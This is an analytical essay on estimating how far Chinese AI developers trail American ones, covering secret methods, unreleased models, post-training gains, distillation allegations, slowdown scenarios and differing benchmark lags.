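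Researchers who change jobs carry ideas both to and from large companies. Some have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, but large companies also hire from small ones and from universities. The flow of researchers from American companies to China is probably weaker. Epoch AI says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay, and that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

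### An allowance for secrets

If the leader's efficiency grows by a factor of a each year and the follower gets each improvement τ years later, the efficiency ratio due to secrecy is

A(leader) / A(follower) = a^τ

For a pretraining method, τ is unlikely to be much less than three months even if the secret leaks at once, because the follower still has to train a new model. An upper value of 12 months seems reasonable because the full benefits of reasoning spread slowly, though some secrets surely last longer. With a = 10, the efficiency ratio is then between 1.8 and 10, with a middle value of about 4.2.

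If physical compute also grows fourfold a year, g is 40, and secrecy adds between 2 and 7.5 months to the lead, or 4.7 ± 2.8 months. That is a large allowance for something nobody outside the companies can observe. But leaving it out would mean assuming that the follower gets every new method immediately, which is less plausible than any value in the range.

### Models that developers haven't released

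A company may also have a better model than any it has shown the public. OpenAI's graph includes an internal model that has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 and that Cotra and Denain left out of their fit. It needn't involve a secret method, since OpenAI may just have trained it with more compute.

Unreleased models distort an estimate based on test scores, because the scores date each company's progress by its releases. If H is the time between a company's finishing a model and releasing it, then

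actual lead = measured lead + H(leader) − H(follower)

Suppose an American company leads its Chinese rival by six months on public scores. If the American company holds its models back for three months and the rival holds its own back for one, the actual lead is eight months. If both wait equally long, the measured lead is correct. If an input-based estimate already includes the compute used in unreleased runs, adding a correction for release delays would count the same lead twice.

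There is little evidence on how large H is. METR's assessment of Anthropic includes a graph with capability scores for some unreleased models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. On the graph's trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. But dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same pretrained model, so the gap doesn't indicate how long Anthropic keeps an entirely new model private.

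H could also grow. Epoch AI has suggested that leading developers might keep their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers, partly because rivals can train on the outputs of any model they release. Public test scores would then understate the lead by more each year, and outsiders might mistake the leader's growing secrecy for a slowdown.

### How open the Chinese developers are

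Outsiders know more about many Chinese models than about the American ones they compete with, because several Chinese companies release their models' weights. Anyone can then count the parameters, study the design and measure the loss on any text. They can't tell from the weights how many tokens the developer used for training, where the data came from or which experiments failed, so training compute remains uncertain unless the company also publishes a technical report.

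This openness varies by company and may not last. After DeepSeek released R1, several other Chinese companies released open models, including Baidu, which abandoned its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5. By April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving further towards closed releases. Most of Alibaba's models were still open, but its best ones had been closed since mid-2024. Open releases continued after April. Ivanov's collection of open-weight models runs to July 2026 and would have included DeepSeek V4 Pro if it had fitted on the available machine.

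American companies can read a Chinese company's technical report and adopt whatever is useful, so a published Chinese method can't give its inventor an advantage for long. The American efficiency advantage over a fully open rival, R, is therefore unlikely to be much below 1, but it could be far above 1, since the rival can't read about the Americans' unpublished methods. If the Chinese developer is closed, an analyst can't assume this lower limit and has to allow for secrets on both sides.

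## Allowing for abilities that later post-training can unlock

A developer can make a model much more capable after pretraining, sometimes long after releasing it. The developer can do more reinforcement learning, fine-tune the model (train it further on a small, chosen set of examples), give it tools such as a web browser, or let it reason for longer before it answers. Engineers can also write scaffolding, ordinary software that splits a task into steps and passes results between copies of a model. Most of these methods cost far less than pretraining. An estimate based on what two rivals' models can do today therefore leaves out the abilities these methods could still unlock, and one rival's model may have much more to gain than the other's.

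### Measuring cheap improvements in units of compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a unit for these gains. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. An analyst calculates it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
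2. Measure its score with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide to get CEG = C′ / C.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the score of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP from 40% to 55%, and an ordinary model would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP to score 55%, so the CEG is 5. Substituting the CEG for R in the months formula gives 8.4 months of frontier growth at g = 10. A CEG of 20 would equal almost 16 months.

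Davidson and colleagues relied only on published results, looking for cases in which a model with some improvement beat a larger model without it. Each such case gives a lower bound on the CEG. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the CEG was over 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's pretraining.

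These are some of their other estimates:

| Improvement | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a web browser | over 13 on factual questions | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| An agent that assigns tasks to copies of itself | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
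| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Learning to follow instructions from human feedback | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

The last row shows why an analyst shouldn't multiply a lead ratio by one of these numbers. More pretraining improves a model at nearly everything, while a browser mostly helps with questions whose answers are on the web. Some of the factors are also probably too high. GPT-3 dates from 2020, before researchers learned to divide compute well between parameters and data, so a better-designed model might have matched Toolformer with much less than 20 times its compute. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative in aggregate. They estimated that most of the improvements were worth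 more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and that fine-tuning usually used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining.

### What reasoning training did to models with the same loss

Kaplan's article of December 2026 has better evidence on the size of the gain, because it compares finished models on a broad index and also gives their pretraining loss. The index is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 reported these figures from it:

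| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so the losses in the middle column can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. GPT-4o and o1 have identical loss, which also supports Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI built o1 on top of GPT-4o. In Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

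Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's nearly flat loss curve that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. An analyst who followed only OpenAI's pretraining would have missed most of that progress.

But equal loss doesn't prove that two pretrained models were equally good. Kaplan points out that developers can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how they reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) near the end of training. Some of the index gains could therefore come from pretraining improvements that the loss figures don't show. Those improvements seem unlikely to explain 22 points, since GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored only 10 points higher.

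### From index points to months

To convert a jump on the index into months, an analyst divides it by the frontier's rate of gain. Epoch AI puts this rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 since. But those figures are for Epoch AI's public index, and Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, scores on the two aren't directly comparable. Both versions give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130, but a ten-point gain may not mean the same on each.

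It is safer to use a rate from Anthropic's own index. Anthropic's models went from 130 in June 2024 to 169.9 in June 2026, when the company released Fable 5, or about 20 points a year. METR's graph of more recent Anthropic models has a trend of 29 points a year. This table converts the jumps at all three rates:

| Jump | Points | Months at 15 points a year | Months at 20 | Months at 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
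| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 10.5 | 8.4 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 15.5 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 22 | 17.6 | 13.2 | 9.1 |

The middle column of months is probably the most reasonable for these models, since it uses the right index and covers most of the right period. In that column, the jump from GPT-4o to o3 is worth about 13 months of progress, or a factor of about 13 in effective compute if g is 10. In early 2024, an analyst using the older rate of 8 points a year would have counted the same 22-point gain as nearly three years of progress. The rates include gains from reasoning training, so dividing by them makes that training look less exceptional than it was.

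Because of latent ability, a comparison of finished models can be wrong about which company is in the stronger position. Suppose one company's best model is o3 and a rival's is GPT-4.5. On the index, the rival is 12 points behind, or about seven months at 20 points a year. But the rival has the better pretrained model. If reasoning training added 22 points to GPT-4.5, as it did to GPT-4o, the rival would score 159 and lead by six months. The gain might not carry over in full, and a large model that reasons at length is expensive to run, but the rival would still be in the stronger position.

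These gains are also less general than a single index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved faster on three measures weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers during reinforcement learning. It found no sign of a speed-up on a fourth, WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but with few older results, a speed-up would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI also notes that developers introduced longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning within the same few months, so it can't tell from the data how much each contributed. A rival that has enough compute for the training but not for the longer answers might get only part of the gain.

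### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or reveal them?

How much latent ability a model has depends partly on whether reinforcement learning teaches it to do new things or makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Pachocki leans towards the second view, writing that the various methods applied to AI models mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining.

Researchers test this by letting a model try each problem many times. The pass@k score is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, then

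pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a certain problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per attempt from 1% to 60%, the model's single-attempt score on such problems rises 60-fold, even though the pretrained model could already solve them.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used this test to compare pretrained models with the same models after reinforcement learning. It covered several model families, sizes and training algorithms, all with automatically checkable rewards. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but their advantage tended to disappear, and sometimes reversed, when both versions had many attempts. The paper concludes that every line of reasoning the trained models used was already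 present in the pretrained ones. The trained models could also no longer solve some problems that the pretrained models could.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this result for standard training and explains it. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, but during training the model never succeeds on the problems that would require a new ability.

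A curriculum, in which a model practises on suitable easier problems first, could get around this. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at it during training. The chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.2%. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to 5%, the chance of at least one success becomes 56%, and reinforcement learning can build on the attempts that succeed. The paper argues that training of this kind can take a model beyond what its pretrained version could do. So the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since the first describes the usual method and the second describes a way to improve it.

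Kaplan's figures can't settle the question, because the index has no scores for the pretrained models given hundreds of attempts. The distinction also may not matter much for long tasks. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time finishes the task 12% of the time, but at 99% a step it finishes 82% of the time. Training that only made the model more reliable would therefore turn an almost useless agent into a useful one. Similarly, a model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't check its answers.

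Whether reinforcement learning only reveals existing abilities matters more for how long a lead will last. If it does, the pretrained model sets a ceiling. A follower can approach its own ceiling quickly and with little compute, but then has to do more pretraining, where the leader's larger clusters give it an advantage. If the follower publishes its weights, an analyst could estimate that ceiling by giving the pretrained model many attempts at each problem.

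If reinforcement learning adds abilities, the ceiling is much less firm. A follower with a mediocre pretrained model could keep improving it, but probably only by using far more compute than the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed. The side with more chips would then have an advantage in post-training too, and an estimate of C that left out post-training would miss a growing part of the lead. A follower could make large gains over a few months in either case. Over several years, however, the advantage would go to whoever can do the most training of every kind, rather than to whoever has the best pretrained model, as in the first case.

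### What a follower can gain without new chips

A follower that already has a strong pretrained model can improve its position much faster than it could build a data centre. If the model was pretrained with 10^26 FLOP, fine-tuning it with 1% as much compute takes 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s can perform in about three days at 40% utilisation in BF16. Reinforcement learning with 10% as much compute would take them about a month at that utilisation. It would probably take somewhat longer in practice, because chips usually reach lower utilisation when generating the model's attempts than during pretraining.

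Generating attempts during post-training is much the same work as running a finished model for customers. Nvidia's H20 chip is far better at running models than at training them, so American export controls may hold back Chinese post-training less than Chinese pretraining.

The obvious example is DeepSeek's R1, released a month after DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, which came out in December 2024. In that month the public saw a Chinese developer go from a good conventional model to a reasoning model without a new generation of chips. DeepSeek may have started the reasoning training well before either release, so the gap between them doesn't show how long the work took.

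Besides computation, developers need environments, which are tasks for the model to practise on with reliable ways of scoring the results. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of them, and that a scoring mistake in even one can train unwanted behaviour into the model. A follower that knows the general method but has few good environments may need months to build more. It can shorten this work by training on the leader's outputs.

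A leader can unlock abilities in its own models just as quickly, which complicates any plan to slow AI development by limiting pretraining. Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan objects that developers under such a limit would turn to smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, and might move some ordinary text prediction into post-training. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. This delay limits one source of progress, but Anthropic and its rivals could still improve their existing models.

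### When the gains cancel out

Like any shared gain, a new post-training method leaves the lead ratio unchanged if it helps both sides equally and at the same time. In general, if U is the number of months of frontier progress that a side could still unlock in its existing models, then

lead after unlocking = present lead + U(leader) − U(follower)

In the table below, the lead ratio starts at 10 at g = 10, and the method introduced has a CEG of 5 unless otherwise stated.

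| Who benefits | New lead ratio | New lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 10 | 12 |
| Only the follower | 2 | 3.6 |
| Only the leader | 50 | 20.4 |
| Both, but the leader's CEG is 8 | 16 | 14.4 |

The last case is realistic because some methods help larger models more. Davidson and colleagues note that thinking step by step usually improves large models more than small ones, and that many other methods work only once a model is large enough. The same post-training recipe can therefore improve a leader's model more than a follower's if the leader's model is larger.

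Running costs also favour the side with more chips. A method that makes each answer 80 times as expensive may be fine for a demonstration, or for a government that needs a few hundred answers, but it is much less useful to a company that wants to run a million copies. A follower could match the leader's best score this way and still be unable to use the ability on anything like the same scale.

The follower gains more when the leader has already used a method and the follower hasn't. This ordinary catch-up can be large. But rivals may not exploit a method at the same time, even when both know about it. OpenAI overtook its competitors after introducing reasoning models and led for a while before Anthropic took the lead. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic got the full benefit of reasoning training a year late, the same improvement first lengthened OpenAI's lead and later removed it.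 An analyst who measured the gap in the middle of 2025 would have been wrong to treat it as permanent, because it reflected timing rather than strength.

### How much to allow for it

Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year already includes post-training gains, and so do scores for finished models. To avoid double counting, analysts should include in U only gains that neither the estimate nor the scores yet reflect.

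Nobody can observe that gain directly, but analysts can narrow it down for a rival that releases its weights. They can fine-tune the rival's model, give it better tools and measure how much it improves. They can't do this properly with a closed American model, so outsiders may know more about the follower's latent ability than the leader's. Even for an open model, the test gives only a lower bound, because someone may later find a better method.

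Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* offers a sensible way to report the uncertainty. It makes one forecast for models with little optimisation of their tools, prompts and scaffolding, and a higher one for models with a lot. An analyst could similarly make a low and a high estimate for each rival, then calculate the lead twice, first using the leader's low estimate and the follower's high one, then using the leader's high estimate and the follower's low one.

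The jump from GPT-4o to o1 equals about nine months of progress at 20 points a year. This is a reasonable upper value for U, though the jump to o3 was larger. Suppose each side has between zero and nine months of unrealised gain, with every value equally likely and the two sides independent. The difference between them then has a 90% range of about six months in either direction. If methods spread quickly, the range would be narrower, because both sides would tend to benefit from the same discoveries.

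This allowance can lengthen or shorten the estimated lead, whereas the allowance for secret methods mostly lengthens it. An analyst who estimates the American lead at five months would have to include the possibility that the Chinese developer is already slightly ahead in everything except the last, cheapest stage of training.

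## Separating a follower's own progress from what it takes from the leader

A follower can get help with that last stage from the leader by distilling the leader's models (training its own models on their answers), copying the leader's methods, or hiring its researchers. Each of these makes the follower's models look more efficient, but the gains would eventually stop if the leader had nothing new to take.

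If B is the factor by which borrowing cuts the compute that a follower needs, then

A(follower) = A(own) × B

and the lead ratio without borrowing would be R × B. Suppose the leader has ten times the compute and the two sides' own algorithms are equally good. At g = 10, the lead is 12 months without borrowing. If borrowing saves the follower a factor of 3, the lead is 6.3 months.

The scores of a follower's finished models already reflect what it has taken from the leader. An analyst who instead estimates the follower's progress from its published methods leaves those gains out and will overestimate the present lead.

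### Inventing, copying and distilling

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference in efficiency by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or distilling their models.

A follower could take the lead only through its own inventions, but companies with more compute probably have the advantage in inventing. Copying takes months, and leaders also copy followers, so part of the gain cancels out. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3% when firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Market value isn't compute, but an effect of that size gives little reason to think that copying could offset a tenfold gap.

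That leaves distillation. The best public data on it come from an experiment in which DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The scores below are for AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (mostly easier problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
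| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but little of it on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. An analyst who looked only at MATH would conclude that distillation could close almost any compute gap.

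A broader comparison gives a smaller estimate. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is about a sixth of the compute, which corresponds to 9.3 months at g = 10. Epoch AI treats the factor of 6 as an upper bound on distillation's contribution because Olmo 3's developers also made other improvements.

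Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same breadth of ability. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their developers targeted than on other work, so estimates based on a few benchmarks can exaggerate the saving.

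### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects article by the Allen Institute researcher Nathan Lambert. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to people affiliated with Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American think tank SCSP, collects these figures and says nobody has independently verified them.

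Lambert estimates that the exchanges in the February accusation contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. The Qwen experiment needed only about 4 billion. At the same rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share would be 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, which may be enough to matter, though Lambert calls it negligible. How much it helped would depend on what DeepSeek asked. Anthropic says some of the requests were to grade other answers or rewrite politically sensitive ones.

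The followers gained very little raw computation this way. Generating 400 billion tokens with a model of 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's revised guess for Opus 4, takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.4% of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The answers are valuable because they reflect training that the follower didn't have to do.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went much further than Anthropic's counts. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of their AI development. It also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) argues that the timing makes any effect on K3 unlikely, since Anthropic released Fable 5 in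 June and K3 was out by late July.

The agencies may have evidence that Lambert lacks, but their advisory is unreliable on dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither was available by mid-2025, and DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. Later updates to R1 and V3 might explain why the advisory lists newer models, but not the period it gives.

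The companies' behaviour is a better argument for reliance. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, another American think tank, argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put this much effort into something that didn't help them. That is good evidence that distillation is useful, but weaker evidence that the companies depend on it, because an easier method can be worth using even when a company could make progress without it.

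Most participants in this dispute have a stake in it. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and SCSP presents its report as a guide to protecting the American lead. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used the issue to unite its branches of government around a policy. Lambert builds open models partly with other models' outputs, and so has reason to oppose a crackdown.

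### The case that Chinese developers could manage without it

The strongest evidence against a follower's dependence on the leader comes from how developers now train reasoning models. Reinforcement learning uses a model's own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils, argues that borrowed answers mostly give the model a starting point, and that the large gains come afterwards and depend on good training environments and reliable scoring. Lambert also thinks distillation matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's performance.

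Alongside R1, DeepSeek trained a version without borrowed reasoning, using only reinforcement learning on a pretrained model. The method worked, though it was less efficient and the resulting model was somewhat odd. The experiment would be harder to repeat cleanly in 2026 because AI-written reasoning is now all over the internet, and therefore in pretraining data.

Chinese developers have also found efficiency gains of their own. An industry analyst told Osmonbekov that they had cut the computation needed for attention, the calculation by which a model relates each piece of text to the others, by an order of magnitude. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. Fedasiuk supports sanctions for fraudulent access but expects that ending such access would slow Chinese progress without stopping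 it.

American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its own model. Any gain American developers make this way partly offsets B.

The case for independence has gaps. A follower can use the leader's model to grade its own model's attempts, so reinforcement learning can also borrow from the leader. Lambert doubts that anyone could afford to do this at scale with the strongest models. Without the leader's model, the follower would also need another source of expert answers. American developers pay companies such as Scale and Mercor to collect them from people, and CNAS sees the small size of China's equivalent industry as a sign of dependence. The Zyphra researcher thinks China has plenty of suitable experts and that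 its developers distil because it is cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worse for independent developers than for large technology companies with their own data.

Test scores can't show how much of a follower's progress is its own and how much came from the leader. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would Chinese developers concentrating on commercially useful skills. Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model with and without the borrowed data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

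A reasonable range for B is therefore from 1 (no net benefit) to 6 (Olmo 3's upper bound). At g = 10, that is zero to 9.3 months, with a midpoint of 4.7, so a measured lead of seven months could have been 7 to 16 months without borrowing. Cutting off access now wouldn't restore those months, because the followers keep the models they have trained, and other Chinese developers can distil from them.

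### If the leader slowed down

The distinction matters most to a leader considering slowing down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a December post on LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the useful quantity is the gap that would exist if American companies slowed. They divide Chinese capabilities into those China develops itself and those it derives from the United States.

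Those categories don't quite match what would stop in a slowdown. Chinese companies could go on smuggling American chips, for example, however slowly American research moved. Taking each source of progress in turn gives roughly this:

| Source of Chinese progress | Likely effect of an American slowdown |
|---|---|
| Distillation from American models | Continues with existing models, then fades as Chinese models approach their level |
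| Espionage and returning researchers | Continues while there are American secrets left to learn |
| Using American models to help with research | Continues, but the help improves more slowly |
| Training environments bought from American suppliers | Continues unless the suppliers stop selling |
| Smuggled chips | Continues |
| China's own chips, researchers and data | Continues |

Very little would stop at once. How soon China caught up would depend on how fast it could progress alone and whether American companies also cut off access to their models. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, which is a lead ratio of 3.8 if effective compute grows tenfold a year (g = 10). The next table shows how long the follower would need to catch up if it could no longer borrow anything from the leader. "Half speed" means that the leader's effective compute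 grows 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold.

| Follower's own yearly growth | Leader stops | Leader continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (needs no help) | 7 months | 14 months |
| 5-fold | 10 months | 35 months |
| 2.5-fold | 18 months | Never; the gap widens |

The same seven-month lead could therefore allow a long slowdown or a short one. *America First*, a newsletter essay from summer 2026, imagines the situation in the last row. It suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American companies alone might slow both countries. Its author calls this speculation and asks for a measure of how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

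If the leader slows down but leaves its models open to distillation, the last two rows don't apply at first. The follower could keep up roughly its present tenfold growth until it neared the leader's best released model, so it might almost catch up in 7 or 14 months, however fast it could progress on its own. Its dependence on the leader would hold it back only after that. Even then, the leader's best released model isn't a strict limit, because a distilled model can surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from Opus.

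This is a problem for some proposals to slow down. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as limiting research while continuing to deploy AI, which would leave distillation possible. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can distil or steal most of it, and places more weight on a national compute advantage of about nine to one. Parrack estimates that a single leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, the American developer could slow its research to a little over half speed and still match its rival, even after losing its entire present lead.

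## Checking the estimate against benchmark lags

Benchmark lags are the best available check on an input-based estimate, but the lags analysts published for Chinese models in 2026 ranged from about six weeks to eight months. The figures for a single model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, span most of that range.

### Reading a lag off test scores

A benchmark lag is the number of days since one of the leader's models first matched or beat the follower's best score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag for models with downloadable weights. A newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index designed for comparing models over time. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days, counted from the day Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level.

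By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so measuring just before a release gives a longer lag than measuring just after it. The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro by late October, before it published the weights. Counting from then would shorten the lag at release to eight weeks or less.

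The time the follower needs to match the leader's present model is a different quantity and has to be forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an article by a pseudonymous analyst, calculated both quantities for Kimi K3 in July. The model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But Anthropic had released a stronger model, Mythos Preview, to selected customers in April, and the trend in Chinese scores suggested that China would match it in March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. This forward-looking lag was longer because American scores were rising faster.

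The lag is a range of 4.4 to 5.3 months because developers release models in steps. Kimi K3 scored between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro, so the lag is 5.3 months counted from the weaker model and 4.4 months counted from the stronger one. scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines, which gave 6.1 months. Trend lines are less sensitive to the date of any one release, but they hide sudden changes.

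### Why the published figures differ

The American government does its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports its result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a June model from Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. It found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Here are the main figures for 2026, with Epoch AI's longer average for comparison:

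| Source | Follower | Test or index | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 on average |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests | 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
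| Raschka | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 |

Some of these figures compare countries, and others compare open models with closed ones. The two comparisons gave similar results in 2026 because the best open models were Chinese, but an American open model could shorten the lag between open and closed models without any change in China's position.

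The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questioned CAISI's figure for DeepSeek because CAISI showed a widening gap while independent indexes showed a steady one. It suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. Less than three months later, CAISI reported a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, which is some evidence against that. The UK's AI Security Institute also found a narrowing gap in cyber capabilities, putting recent open models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

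The choice of index explains more of the disagreement. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, sets the weight of each test in its Intelligence Index by hand. When Kimi K3 came out, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index, according to scaling01. Epoch AI's index instead uses item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. In its usual form,

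expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's capability, d is the capability needed to score 50%, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model gains little on the index by doing well on easy tests. CAISI uses a similar method.

A gap in percentage points is also a poor measure of a lead, because under the formula the same difference in capability can produce a small gap on one test and a large gap on another. Suppose the leader is ahead by one unit of s × θ. On an easy test, where s(θ − d) is 4 for the leader and 3 for the follower, they score 98% and 95%, a gap of 3 points. On a hard test, where the values are 0.5 and −0.5, they score 62% and 38%, a gap of 24 points.

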